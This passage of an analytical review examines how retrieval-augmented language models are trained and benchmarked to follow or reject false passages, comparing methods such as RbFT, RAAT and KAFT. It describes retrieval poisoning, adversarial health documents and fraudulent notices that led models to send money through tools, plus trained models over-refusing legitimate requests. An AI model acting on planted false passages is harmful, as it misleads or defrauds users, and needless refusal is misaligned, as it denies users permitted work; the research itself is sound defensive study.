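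The researchers swap each of the five passages in an input for a defective one with probability τ. They use values of τ from 0.2 to 1.0 in both training and testing. If the swaps are independent, all five passages are defective in about 1% of inputs at τ = 0.4, 33% at 0.8, and 100% at 1.0. So the model sometimes has to give an answer that no passage supports.

RbFT (robust fine-tuning) combines two tasks. In "defects detection", the model labels each passage as helpful for answering the question, possibly relevant but unhelpful, irrelevant, or containing incorrect information. In "utility extraction", the model sees the same kind of defective input and outputs the dataset's answer. The table shows average exact match on three question sets.

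| Passages in the input | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama with RbFT | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen with RbFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5 | – | 20.8 | – |
| As retrieved | 43.8 | 48.4 | 41.8 | 45.4 |
| Each made counterfactual with probability 0.4 | 32.8 | 44.2 | 30.4 | 40.4 |
| All counterfactual | 9.0 | 33.8 | 8.9 | 25.1 |

These gains are large and add almost nothing to the time needed to answer a question. AstuteRAG has an untuned model reconcile its memory with the passages over several steps. With Llama, it scored 19.6 when all passages were counterfactual and took about 17 times as long.

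Llama with RbFT scores 33.8 when every passage is false, which is surprising because the original model scores only 26.5 with no passages. Some of the difference probably comes from practice with this type of question. The trained model's score with five irrelevant passages, 28.2, is a rough estimate of what it can do from memory. It still scores 5.6 points higher with false passages than with irrelevant ones, so the false passages must contain something useful.

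One of Tu and colleagues' examples suggests that counterfactual passages may still contain clues to the correct answer. The question asks for the Canadian city where the group that took over Roden Brothers in 1953 had its headquarters. The passages mention that Roden Brothers started in Toronto and that Henry Birks and Sons bought the company. The original model answered "Toronto", while the trained one correctly answered "Montreal". The buyer's name could have helped it recall the city. For other questions, the false answer itself could be a clue. If a question asks which of two airports is closer to the centre of its city, a model that has learned to reject the passages' answer can pick the other airport without recalling anything about either.

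When all passages were counterfactual, Llama scored 22.7 after training on detection plus ordinary questions, 30.3 after training only to answer from defective passages, and 33.8 after both. With passages as retrieved, training on the answering task alone left Llama at 42.7, slightly worse than before training, while detection plus ordinary questions raised its score to 49.7. Training with only a reject label seems to make a model slightly less likely to use good passages, and practice at telling good passages from bad makes up for it.

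### What a reject label can teach

Unlike follow labels, reject labels don't discourage a reader from memorising answers. Under reject labels, the target is "Hungary" with either version of the Warsaw Pact passage, so the reader can bring its loss close to zero by memorising the answer and ignoring the passages. But memorising doesn't help with new questions, so the gains in the tests above must come from cues that also exist in unfamiliar inputs. None of these methods provides information about who published a passage, as a credibility label would, so the remaining cues are the model's own memory, agreement with other passages, and traces of the editing.

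Developers usually intend memory to be the cue for rejecting a passage. A model that remembers where the ministers met can recognise the Russia passage as false and supply the right answer. Larger models sometimes do this without special training. *Cited but Unused* (2026) reports that some models' answers included the altered value from the passages, the value they remembered, and an objection that the source seemed wrong. This never happened with models below 7 billion parameters and happened once at 7 billion, but it made up a quarter of the records for Qwen2.5-14B.

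A model's memory can be outdated, for example after a change of president, and a correct passage then contradicts it. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) reports that methods that answer mainly from memory miss information that a correct context could have provided.

In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, Yigit-Sert (2026) proposes a test that holds memory fixed by using only questions a model answers correctly without retrieval. The model is then given correct passages, misleading ones, or a mixture. Also running the test on questions the model cannot answer from memory would show how much of its resistance to misleading passages remains when memory cannot help.

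A model can use agreement between passages to reject a counterfactual one even if it has not memorized the answer. If four passages say Hungary and one says Russia, Hungary is the better guess, as long as the four didn't copy one another. But RAAT and RbFT do little to teach this. RAAT's counterfactual inputs set one passage against one other, so neither answer has a majority. When RbFT makes every passage counterfactual, the passages agree on the wrong answer, and a model that counted them would be wrong every time.

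By default, models may not choose an answer by counting the passages that support it. Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, tested a FiD reader that received 100 passages per question, of which about 17 mentioned the answer on Natural Questions. They replaced the answer in a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the passages that mentioned it, choosing them at random or starting with those that the search system or the reader itself ranked highest. The reader seemed to rely on a handful of top passages and ignore lower-ranked ones, even when these contained the answer. An attacker who gets a false page to the top of the results may therefore not need to control most of the passages.

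Traces of editing, such as the leftover "Gaye Raymond", are the least useful cue in practice because real errors like outdated web pages and carefully written falsehoods don't contain them. Unfortunately, several results suggest that models learn to use these traces.

Hong and colleagues' discriminator judges each passage separately, so it cannot check whether passages agree. Memory alone seems too weak to explain its success, because FiD answered only 14.7% of the test questions correctly without passages, while the discriminator caught about 65% of the alterations. Memory could still account for some of this, since recognising a false statement is easier than recalling the true one. The researchers argue that the discriminator does not depend on shortcuts, because it also worked on TriviaQA after training only on Natural Questions. However, they altered the passages in both datasets by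 the same methods, so any traces left by the alterations would have carried over.

Another of their experiments suggests that discriminators detect traces left by altering a passage. They trained discriminators on entity swaps, on rewritten passages, or on both, tested them on each kind, and concluded that handling both kinds requires training on both. If the discriminators mainly compared passages with remembered facts, the method of alteration should matter less. However, the two kinds differ in more than the method, because some of the rewritten passages negate or remove the answer instead of replacing it.

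A rough calculation for RAAT raises a similar suspicion. Suppose a model can tell which of the two passages is false for a share k of the questions and picks one at random for the rest. It keeps (1 + k)/2 of the accuracy it has with the golden passage alone. The Llama 2 model trained only on golden passages kept 88% of its accuracy, which implies that k is about 77%. With RAAT it kept 99%, so k is about 98%. A model can therefore often choose correctly without practice on altered passages, perhaps from memory or because the unedited text is more coherent. But a 7-billion-parameter model is unlikely to have memorized the facts behind 98% of the questions, and 4,500 training questions can't have taught it the answers to new ones. Practice at spotting edits is a more plausible explanation for the improvement. The order of the passages could also explain it, if the golden passage always comes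 first, as it does in the paper's notation.

Experiments can test whether a model is responding to the changed content of a passage or to signs that the passage was edited. *ChainCheck* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) did this for the related task of judging whether a set of passages contains every link in a chain of evidence. Test designers usually break the chain by changing the name of the linking entity in one passage. A scorer that used only the probability a language model assigned to the text of each passage ranked the original set above the broken one in 99.7% of pairs, without examining the chain.

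Their remedy is a third set of passages, in which the linking entity is changed consistently everywhere, so that the text contains edits but the chain still holds. With A for the original set, B for the consistently edited set and D for the broken one, they compute

edit effect = P(A scores above B) − 0.5,

chain effect = P(B scores above D) − 0.5.

A system that responds only to editing has a large edit effect and little or no chain effect. On a new set of 2,276 pairs, five of the six trained systems responded more to editing than to the chain.

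The equivalent control for reject labels would be an edited passage with no error. Hong and colleagues mention an accidental example, in which the software replaces "Samuel Clemens" with "Mark Twain", another name for the same author. A model that rejects this passage has learned to distrust edited text, whether or not it is true. Hong, Fang, Tu and their colleagues report no such control, so their scores don't measure how much of the resistance would remain against an ordinary mistake.

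### Smaller gains in stronger models

Some of this training may also become unnecessary. *Revisiting Robust RAG* (Ding, Tao and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of training models to cope with poor retrieval. The simple methods differed only in which passage they paired with each training question, such as the top search result or a random one. The elaborate ones were RAAT and invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which penalises differences in loss between retrieval conditions.

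IRM gave the older Llama 2 7B an average exact match of 46.7 across four question sets, compared with 41.1 for training on random retrieved passages. With Llama 3 8B, random passages did better, averaging 48.3 to IRM's 46.9. RAAT scored below random passages on both models, averaging 40.6 on Llama 2 and 44.3 on Llama 3. On TriviaQA, the best of four ways of choosing training passages beat the worst by 14.7% on Llama 2 and by 4.4% on Llama 3.

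Ding and colleagues think that stronger models can already do much of what the elaborate methods are meant to teach. Before any of this training, Llama 2 was on average more confident in its wrong answers on HotpotQA than in its right ones, while the reverse was true of Llama 3.

But the test passages were ordinary, unaltered search results. The findings show that elaborate training is losing its advantage against passages that don't answer the question. Greater model ability hasn't removed the separate problem of passages that state a convincing wrong answer, since misleading hints still lowered GPT-5.5's accuracy in the tests by Sun and colleagues.

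### Pairing false messages with genuine ones

A model that learns to reject false text may start rejecting true text too. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by pairing false and genuine examples in training. Their inputs are messages that a user shows the model, such as a notice about a payment or a deadline, rather than retrieved passages. The user then asks the model to act on the message with a simulated tool, for instance by submitting a form or sending money.

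The study first shows that models can recognise a false message and still act on it. Five models rated the credibility of each notice before receiving the user's request. They then carried out the harmful action for 27% to 99% of the notices they had rated untrustworthy, depending on the model.

The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B to refuse 249 false notices and to take the action requested in 249 genuine counterparts. They trained a control group of models for just as long, but only on genuine notices. The tests used 204 real attacks, taken from fact-checkers' archives and fraudulent text messages, and 203 genuine requests. The table shows how often models took the requested action when they had to rate the message first.

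| | Untrained | Trained on genuine notices only | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, real attacks | 77.5% | 97.2% | 27.3% |
| Llama, genuine requests | 97.5% | 99.5% | 96.6% |
| Gemma, real attacks | 86.8% | 98.7% | 15.5% |
| Gemma, genuine requests | 97.5% | 99.3% | 83.9% |

Training on genuine notices alone made both models more willing to act on attacks. Training on both genuine notices and attacks protected both models strongly, with few side effects for Llama, but Gemma also began to refuse many legitimate requests. The protection was much weaker when the models did not have to rate the message first, with Llama acting on 70.9% of the attacks and Gemma on 43.8%. Llama's results in that setting varied so much between training runs that its improvement over the control could be due to chance.

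The refusal target is easier to learn than "Hungary", because the model doesn't have to find out what is true. The cues also differ. The training notices come from fictional organisations, so the model can't use memory to tell which are false, and it has no second message to compare. In one training pair, the false notice says that Brookfield University is closing and that students must reapply for financial aid by 5 PM or lose it, while the genuine one invites students to register for a volunteer fair. A model could tell these apart by learning to refuse urgent requests that involve money. That rule is sensible for fraudulent messages and probably helped with the real attacks, but the Russia passage contains no threat or deadline.

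## Can one model satisfy both kinds of label?

A developer might want one model to follow passages in a document-reading tool and to resist false ones in a public search service. Mixing the two kinds of training data can work if something in the input distinguishes the two situations. But if the same input has "Russia" as its target in some examples and "Hungary" in others, no model can satisfy both labels, however large it is.

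### Two labels for one input

Suppose the Warsaw Pact question and the Russia passage carry the follow label in a share α of cases and the reject label in the rest. Let p be the probability that the model gives "Russia". The remaining 1 − p should go to "Hungary", because probability spent on any other answer only raises the loss. The average loss is then

L(p) = −α log p − (1 − α) log(1 − p).

Its derivative is −α/p + (1 − α)/(1 − p), which is zero when p = α. The best the model can do is reproduce the mixture of labels, and the lowest possible loss is

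H(α) = −α log α − (1 − α) log(1 − α).

With 60% follow labels, the loss cannot fall below 0.673 nats, whereas with consistent labels it could approach zero. At an even split, the minimum is ln 2, or 0.693 nats, the same loss a reader model gets by ignoring the passage and guessing evenly between two answers.

Under greedy decoding, the model always outputs its most probable answer. With 60% follow labels, that answer is "Russia" every time, so the model matches every follow label and no reject labels, or 60% of all labels. If the model instead sampled answers according to their probabilities, it would match 60% of the follow labels and 40% of the reject labels, or only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of all labels.

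Preference training has the same problem in a different form. If a share α of the pairs prefer "Russia" and the rest prefer "Hungary", the DPO loss is lowest when

odds after training = odds before training × [α / (1 − α)]^(1/β),

where the odds are the probability of "Russia" divided by that of "Hungary". At an even split the last factor is 1, so the pairs cancel out and the model keeps whatever preference it started with. With 60% follow labels and β = 0.1, the factor is about 58, and a small majority among the labels can overturn a strong initial preference for "Hungary".

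Reinforcement learning goes further and pushes the model towards ignoring the reject labels altogether. If the reward is 1 for matching the label, always answering "Russia" gives an average reward of 0.6, more than any mixture of answers.

Real training sets seldom repeat an input word for word with two labels. They contain many different questions, and a large model can memorise which ones had follow labels. Its training loss can then fall well below the floor, but memorising these labels doesn't help with new questions. To detect the conflict, a developer has to measure the loss on questions the model hasn't seen.

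The loss floor falls if the input contains a signal that predicts the label, such as an instruction or the name of a source. If the labels are split evenly and the signal is right 90% of the time for each label, the remaining uncertainty is H(0.9). The floor then drops from 0.693 to 0.325, and greedy decoding matches 90% of the labels. A signal that is right 99% of the time lowers the floor to 0.056.

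A weak signal can lower the loss without changing any answers. If 60% of the labels are follow labels and the signal is right 55% of the time, the follow answer, "Russia", remains more probable even when the signal points to the reject label. The signal can change greedy answers only if it is right more often than always guessing the more common label.

### Which recipes collide?

KAFT and RAAT seem to contradict each other, since Li and colleagues train on "Russia" where Fang and colleagues train on "Hungary", but their inputs support different sets of answers. A counterfactual input in KAFT contains one altered passage and nothing that supports the original answer, whereas RAAT always supplies a golden passage as well. This difference matters more than the number of passages, because some KAFT inputs also place the altered statement among several irrelevant ones.

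The table compares the targets of the two recipes with those of RbFT, the method in which Tu and colleagues sometimes make every passage false. A dash means the recipe doesn't include that kind of input.

| Answers that the passages support | KAFT | RAAT | RbFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only "Hungary" | Hungary | Hungary | Hungary |
| Both "Hungary" and "Russia" | – | Hungary | Hungary |
| Neither | Closed-book answer | – | Hungary |
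| Only "Russia" | Russia | – | Hungary |

KAFT and RAAT never give different targets for the same kind of input, so one rule could satisfy both. If the passages support exactly one answer, the model would give that answer. If they support several, it would give the one that best matches its memory. If they support none, it would answer from memory.

This rule makes sense if the collection is somewhat more reliable than the model's memory. The model should then follow the Russia passage when it is alone, because one passage is better evidence than memory. When a golden passage contradicts it, the two equally reliable passages cancel out, so the model should use its memory to choose between them.

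However, the rule fails if the model has no memory of where the ministers met. The model then has no basis for choosing between two passages, and the floor of 0.693 applies again to those questions. A model trained on both recipes might also learn a worse rule that fits the data just as well. If the golden passage always comes first, as in Fang and colleagues' notation, "answer from the first passage" satisfies every label for counterfactual inputs in both recipes. Neither paper trains a model on both kinds of data, so it is unknown which rule a model would learn.

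KAFT and RbFT conflict in the last row, where every passage that answers the question places the meeting in Russia. KAFT trains the model to answer "Russia", while RbFT trains it to answer "Hungary". Longpre et al. and Bi et al. also train models to follow a single altered passage, so their methods conflict with RbFT too. If RbFT's five values of τ are equally common, all five passages are false in about 28% of its counterfactual inputs. The true share of conflicting inputs is probably higher, because the unaltered passages don't always contain the answer.

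The third row contains a smaller conflict. If the model's closed-book answer is "Hungary", both targets agree. If that answer is wrong, KAFT sometimes trains the model to give it, while RbFT trains the model to give an answer it can't get from either the passages or its memory.

The other RbFT task, in which the model labels each passage as helpful or defective, doesn't conflict with KAFT because it has its own prompt. A model can classify the Russia passage as incorrect when a developer asks for an assessment and still report the passage's answer when a developer asks what it contains.

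Even where the two sets of labels really conflict, the conflict might not show up if a developer merged the published datasets. RbFT inputs have five passages and a fixed prompt, so a model could distinguish the recipes by format and satisfy both sets of labels. It would then have learned to accept one false passage but reject five that agree, which isn't a sensible policy. In a deployed system, an input's format also doesn't indicate whether its passages are true.

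The wording of the RbFT prompt is also a problem, because it instructs the model to "answer the question based on the given document" even though the target contradicts the document whenever all the passages are false. Training on such examples could teach a model that this instruction permits it to ignore the text. The model would then be less likely to follow the passages when a developer used similar wording to ask for this.

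### Interference between compatible labels

Two recipes can also interfere with each other when one rule would satisfy both perfectly, because training changes weights that the model uses for every input. The best evidence comes from Li and colleagues' experiment varying what they call context noise. The table gives their controllability scores, the share of altered passages that the model followed. None of the four training sets included an altered passage.

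| Training data | PaLM 62B | T5 XXL |
|---|---|---|
| The dataset's answer is always the target | 15% | 37% |
| Closed-book answer as target if the passage lacks the answer's exact words | 20% | 51% |
| The same, with a stricter test of whether the passage answers the question | 33% | 54% |
| The same, without TriviaQA | 52% | 69% |

The second and third rows treat a passage differently when it mentions the answer without supporting it. A list of Warsaw Pact members contains the word "Hungary", so the exact-words test would count it as relevant and keep "Hungary" as the target. The stricter test also checks the words the passage shares with the question and uses a second model to judge whether the passage implies the answer.

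Li and colleagues count two kinds of example as context noise. In the first, the target is an answer that the passage doesn't imply. In the second, the model has to ignore a passage that does imply an answer, as a reject label on a lone Russia passage requires. The experiment varied only the first kind, so it doesn't directly measure the effect of reject labels.

In RbFT, Tu and colleagues fill some inputs with irrelevant passages and keep the dataset's answer as the target, which is the same kind of target as in the top row of the table. Adding such data to a KAFT training set would probably make the model follow fewer altered passages, even if the labels for those passages did not conflict. The size of the effect is hard to predict, because KAFT's counterfactual examples would train the model to follow altered passages.

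The two kinds of label don't always interfere with each other. KAFT's counterfactual and irrelevant examples teach fairly independent skills, at least to T5 XXL, since reducing either kind mainly weakens the skill it teaches. The model can distinguish these inputs because counterfactual passages contain an answer and irrelevant ones don't. It has much less evidence for separating true passages from false ones.

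A finding by Tu and colleagues suggests how reject training might interfere with follow training. They examined attention, the weights that determine how much each word of the input influences the model's output. In the example about the Canadian city, the trained model put less weight on the wrong answer, "Toronto", and spread its attention more broadly over the passage. To follow the passage, a model needs to pick out "Toronto". However, this is a single example, and attention weights are an uncertain guide to what causes an answer.

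The experiments of Yamin and colleagues are a stronger warning, because their labels never contradicted each other. A typical question is "If Paris were in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" The model has to accept the false premise but still remember that the tower is in Paris. If the premise moved New York to Canada instead, the model should ignore it and answer "France". The question and the model's memory contain everything needed to choose the right behaviour, so a perfect model could bring the loss to zero.

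Fine-tuning small transformers on questions about a fifth of the entities in an invented network of facts taught them to repeat the entity named in the premise. This shortcut always works when the premise changes the second of the two facts in the chain, but fails when the premise is irrelevant. With further training, accuracy fell even on the questions where the shortcut worked.

The trouble seems to come from learning when to override memory, not from fine-tuning in general. To test whether any fine-tuning would have damaged what the models knew, Yamin and colleagues fine-tuned the same kind of model to write out the intermediate steps of ordinary questions with no false premise, and it reached 100% accuracy.

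Including the false-premise questions in the original training solved the problem, and the models learned faster when a special marker identified those questions. The models still had to work out for themselves whether the premise was relevant. The marker may have helped by keeping hypothetical statements separate from the facts the models were supposed to memorise.

The commercial models that Yamin and colleagues tested had a different weakness. They answered yes-or-no questions about causes, such as whether heavy rain promotes cactus growth, assuming that heavy rain makes deserts expand. When the premise contradicted what the models knew, their accuracy fell to around 50%, about what guessing would give. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 160 examples raised its accuracy only slightly. With irrelevant premises, the same fine-tuning helped GPT-4o but made Llama 3.1 8B worse. The researchers suspect that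 commercial models rely more on memory because developers have trained them to be factual.

These results don't rule out a combined recipe. The transformers were tiny, 160 examples is a very small training set, and KAFT did teach large pretrained models to use relevant passages and ignore irrelevant ones. But a developer can't infer from the table of recipes that a model trained on KAFT and RAAT together will learn the sensible rule. The developer would have to train the model and test it on each kind of input.

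### Benchmarks with opposite answer keys

The same disagreement exists among the tests used to compare models. For *FaithEval*, Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2024) took about 1,000 multiple-choice school science questions and had a language model write several paragraphs supporting a wrong option, with claims such as that wood is magnetic. The prompt limits the tested model to "only the information provided in the context", and the wrong option counts as correct. GPT-4o scored 96.3% on the original questions without a passage, but when given the passage it chose the passage's answer only 47.5% of the time. People found that answer in 95% of a sample of the passages.

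Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, used the opposite answer key. For the counterfactual part of their RGB benchmark, they had ChatGPT write questions it could already answer, checked the answers, retrieved documents and edited false answers into them by hand. In the prompt, they warned the model that the documents might contain errors. If the documents did, the model was supposed to write a fixed sentence saying so and then give the correct answer.

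ChatGPT answered 89% of the English questions correctly without documents and 9% with the false ones. A second evaluation, with ChatGPT as the judge, found that it had noticed the errors in 7% of cases. With 100 English questions, the reported correction rate of 57% appears to mean that ChatGPT corrected four of the seven errors it noticed. Chen and colleagues concede that RAG was never designed to correct its documents, since it is meant for cases where the model lacks the knowledge, but they include the test because false information is common on the internet.

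The two benchmarks' prompts ask for different things, so a model that followed instructions perfectly could score 100% on both. The models in these studies are now old, and they failed in opposite ways. ChatGPT rarely corrected the documents even after a warning, while GPT-4o often rejected the passage even when told to use nothing else. The subject matter may explain part of this difference, since elementary science is probably more firmly established in a model's memory than the winner of a particular prize.

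FaithEval also has a task that pairs an original passage with an altered one that disagrees with it, as in RAAT. The correct response is "conflict" rather than either passage's answer, and the prompt includes an instruction to say so. OpenAI's GPT-4 models averaged 89% on this task, and Microsoft's small Phi-3 models averaged 6%. Adding the same instruction to ordinary questions, where there is no conflict, lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 90% to 85% and GPT-4o's from 85% to 83%.

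NQ-Swap shows the disagreement most clearly because researchers have scored the same data both ways. It is a version of Natural Questions with entities replaced by the method of Longpre and colleagues. *When Context Misleads*, which proposes Intent-Guided Decoding, counts either the context answer or the original answer as correct, depending on the prompt's instruction.

Other papers adopt one standard throughout. *FIDES* (2026) treats any drop in accuracy on a contradicting passage as a failure of faithfulness, because the evaluator chose the passage and a bad search result can't be to blame. This is a good way to separate reading errors from retrieval errors, but a drop in accuracy is a failure only if the model should have followed the passage. The test also selects questions on which models have strong memories, where a model that sticks to its memory will usually be right about the world.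 A developer of a public search service might therefore want the behavior that *FIDES* counts as an error.

*Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026) labels the conflicting passage "wrong_context" in its general prompt template, but the label is only a name in the template. The prompt itself contains just the passage, the question and the word "Answer", so it doesn't indicate which answer the evaluator will accept. If the model gives one short answer per question, its share of context answers and its share of original answers can't add up to more than 100%, so its average under the two answer keys can't exceed 50%. Training has the same contradiction when the same prompt is given both kinds of label.

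*FutureBench* (2026) likewise distinguishes FaithEval's test of adherence to the passage from tests of whether answers are factually correct when the context is true or false. The difference is easy to miss in a table of scores, where both results may be labeled "accuracy".

Suppose a model reads the Russia passage and answers "Hungary". Under the scoring rules above, this answer would get no credit on FaithEval and full credit for accuracy on RGB. It would still fail RGB's separate test of error detection, because it doesn't mention that the document is wrong. The next table adds two other possible responses and the scoring rule from ConFiQA, the benchmark behind Context-DPO.

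| Scoring rule | "Hungary" | "Russia" | "Russia according to the passage, but actually Hungary" |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithEval: mentions the context answer | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| RGB accuracy: contains the original answer | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| RGB detection: contains the fixed sentence about errors | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ConFiQA: gives the context answer and not the original one | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| NQ-Swap: F1 against the context answer | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |

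The longest response is arguably the most useful to a reader, since it reports the passage and corrects it. It passes both FaithEval's rule and RGB's accuracy rule, although their answer keys are opposites, because each rule requires only that one answer be present. It fails under ConFiQA because it mentions Hungary. Its F1 score is only 0.25 because just one of its seven words (not counting "the") matches the target, which gives a precision of 1/7 and a recall of 1. A model's rank can therefore depend on how much it writes as well as on which source it follows.

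In *Accept or Repair*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters under the follow standard. Their method needs no training. It samples an answer and keeps it if it appears in the passage. Otherwise, it tries up to two replacements, using decoding methods that strengthen the passage's influence, and rejects any that repeat an unsupported closed-book answer.

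| Method | NQ-Swap (F1) | FaithEval counterfactual (accuracy) | Unaltered NQ passages (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 56.9 | 63.6 | 76.0 |
| Context-aware decoding | 62.4 | 73.7 | 72.5 |
| Accept-or-Repair | 65.2 | 80.4 | 78.2 |

Context-aware decoding raises scores on altered passages but lowers them on unaltered ones, while Accept-or-Repair raises both. Lee and colleagues conclude that checking answers against the passage removes this trade-off. That is plausible, because the correct answer in all three columns is the one the passage supports, so the labels never conflict.

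Accept-or-Repair can't remove the conflict between follow and reject labels. If a model reads the Russia passage and first answers "Hungary", the answer fails the check and the method searches for a replacement, most likely "Russia". The change would raise the model's score on NQ-Swap and lower it under RGB's answer key. If the input also contained the golden passage, "Hungary" would pass the check and the method would keep it. Accept-or-Repair would thus behave much like the rule that reconciles KAFT with RAAT. Like that rule, it would fail when every passage that answers the question is false.

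## What does each label assume about the user and the source?

A user who gives a model the Russia passage and asks where the Warsaw Pact's ministers met may be asking a document question (what the passage states) or a factual question (where the ministers actually met). A historian cataloguing forged documents needs the answer "Russia", while a student writing an essay on the Cold War needs "Hungary".

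For a document question, the follow label is correct even if the passage is false. A model that answers "Hungary" has misreported the text, although the meeting did take place there. Requests to summarise, translate or extract data are usually document questions. If a patient's notes record her belief that antibiotics cured her cold, a model extracting her account should include that belief, perhaps with a separate note that antibiotics don't work on colds.

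For a factual question, the passage and the model's memory are two pieces of evidence, and the right answer depends on which is more reliable. Training examples seldom make clear whether the question is about the facts or about what the passage states. "In which country did Warsaw Pact officials meet to dissolve the alliance?" is worded as a factual question, yet Li and colleagues pair it with the answer "Russia". A developer who chooses that label assumes either that users want to know what the passages state, or that users want the truth and the passages usually contain it. A developer who chooses "Hungary" assumes that users want the truth and that the passages are often false.

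### When a passage outweighs memory

Take a factual question with one right answer. Let r be the probability that the passage gives it (the source reliability) and p the probability that memory does, and suppose for now that the two are independent. If the passage and memory disagree, at most one of them is right:

P(passage right, memory wrong) = r(1 − p),

P(memory right, passage wrong) = p(1 − r).

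Both can also be wrong in different ways, but that possibility doesn't favour either of them. Given a disagreement, the odds for the passage against memory are therefore

r(1 − p) : p(1 − r).

The model should follow the passage when r(1 − p) > p(1 − r), which simplifies to r > p.

The table gives four examples. Its percentages assume that two wrong answers never coincide.

| r | p | Odds in a conflict | Passage right | Memory right | Neither right |
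|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 4.75 to 1 for the passage | 79% | 17% | 4% |
| 0.60 | 0.90 | 6 to 1 for memory | 13% | 78% | 9% |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 5.2 to 1 for memory | 16% | 83% | 1% |
| 0.95 | 0.30 | 44 to 1 for the passage | 93% | 2% | 5% |

A conflict with memory should lower the model's confidence in the passage, even when the passage is still more likely to be right. In the top row, a source that is right 95% of the time is right in only 79% of its conflicts with memory. The three rows with r = 0.95 also show that no fixed label is correct for every conflict, even with a single source. The model should favor its memory over a good encyclopedia when it is almost certain of a fact, and strongly favor the encyclopedia when its memory is vague.

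In practice, passages and memory are often not independent. Models learn much of what they know from web pages, including some that a search engine later retrieves, so a passage and a model's memory can share a mistake. Let s be the probability that both are right, which equals rp under independence. The odds for the passage become

(r − s) : (p − s).

With r = 0.95 and p = 0.8, independence gives s = 0.76. If shared sources raise s to 0.79, the odds for the passage rise from 4.75:1 to 16:1. Dependence changes how confident the model should be but not which answer it should choose, because r − s is greater than p − s whenever r is greater than p. A model that always follows the passage is right on a share r of all questions, and a model that always uses memory is right on a share p. The two models differ only when there is a conflict, so if r is greater than p, the model that follows the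 passage must be right more often in conflicts.

The bigger problem is that r and p vary between questions. A collection that is 95% reliable overall can be much less reliable on a subject that attracts propaganda, and a model that is accurate on most topics may have no training data about last week's election. Conflicts are probably most common on questions like these, where the averages are least informative, so the rule needs values of r and p for each question. Some methods estimate r from information about the publisher, and others estimate p from the model's confidence.

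### Labels as assumptions about reliability

Follow labels train a model to give the passage's answer even when its memory of the fact is reliable. For factual questions, this is the best policy only if r is higher than every value of p, so r must be practically 1 if the questions include well-known facts. Reject labels on lone altered passages train a model to discard the passage even when its memory is poor, which is the best policy only if r is practically 0.

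The altered passages have an r of 0, since the developer made them false. In the controllability tests by Li and colleagues, p was also 1, since the models already knew the answers. Under these conditions, "Russia" is clearly the wrong answer to the factual question. The follow label still makes sense if the developer is teaching the model to answer questions about a document. It also makes sense if the altered passage stands in for the true updates that the model will read after deployment, which is roughly how Longpre and colleagues used it.

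Reject labels have the opposite weakness. They describe the training passages accurately, but the deployed system may search a much better collection. Recipes that mix altered and unaltered passages are less extreme, because the share of unaltered passages acts as an implied value of r. In RbFT, for example, Tu and colleagues replace passages at five rates from 20% to 100%. If the rates are equally common, 60% of the passages in the counterfactual inputs are false, which roughly prepares the model for a collection with r = 0.4. Few developers would knowingly deploy a system on such a collection. If r is really 0.95 and p is 0.8, a model that always answers from memory will be right in 17% of conflicts, while one that always follows the passage will be right in 79%.

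### Four kinds of passage

Suppose an employee asks how many days a week staff may work from home. The company handbook used to allow three days and now allows two. The company sets this policy, so its current handbook can hardly be wrong about it, and r is close to 1. The handbook probably wasn't in the model's training data, so the model can only infer an answer from what other companies do, and p is low. The model should therefore follow the passage. The main danger is that the collection may still contain the old handbook, and a model trained on follow labels would report the old policy just as readily.

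Facts that change after training also favour the passage, and the advantage grows as the model ages. Suppose that a model knew the holder of a political office with probability 0.98 when its training data ended, and that such offices change hands once every five years on average. If the changes happen at random times, then after t years

p = 0.98 × e^(−t/5),

which is about 0.66 after two years. A current news report with r = 0.95 would then win by about 10 to 1. The country where the Warsaw Pact's ministers met in 1991 can't change, so p stays at 0.98 for that question, and a report of the same quality would lose to memory by 2.6 to 1. A sensible policy therefore depends on whether the answer is the kind of thing that changes.

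The same passage can deserve both labels. In one chapter of an alternate-history novel, Germany might win the Second World War. If a reader asks who wins the war in the book, that is a document question and the answer is Germany, even though r is 0 for this claim about the real world. If a search system retrieves the same chapter for a pupil revising for a history exam, the model should disregard it. The question "Who won the war?" could be about the book or about real history, depending on whether the user has just uploaded the novel.

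Health misinformation on the open web is the strongest case for reject labels. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) tested models on common health questions from TREC, a long-running programme for evaluating search systems. It used real documents that TREC's assessors had already labelled helpful or harmful, and adversarial documents that a language model had written to look credible while misleading the reader.

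The adversarial documents substantially reduced the share of answers that agreed with the medical evidence, but the models remained robust if the input also contained helpful documents. This suggests that Fang and colleagues make the task much easier by keeping a golden passage in every input. The models also resisted misinformation about COVID-19 better than misinformation about other health topics. Amirshahi and colleagues think that post-training, the tuning that makes a pretrained model helpful and safe, may explain this. Such training could have raised p for claims about COVID-19, or it could have made the models wary of the whole subject, which would also make them reject true claims. r depends on how often a search engine would return harmful documents, which the study doesn't show because the researchers put the documents directly into the input.

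Health questions also expose an assumption in the rule r > p, which treats both kinds of mistake as equally costly. If believing a false passage does k times as much harm as ignoring a true one, the model should follow the passage only when

r(1 − p) > k × p(1 − r).

With r = 0.95, p = 0.8 and k = 10, the left side is 0.19 and the right side is 0.4. The model should look for another source rather than rely on the passage alone, even though the passage is probably right.

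### Answering a question the user didn't ask

Post-training can lead a model to treat a question about what a document says as a question about what is true. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 940 pairs of short documents. Each document presents a claim as the conclusion of a large study by several institutions. The claim agrees with what models generally believe in the confirming version and contradicts it in the opposing version. The rest of the text is the same, so any difference between a model's summaries of the two versions must come from the claim.

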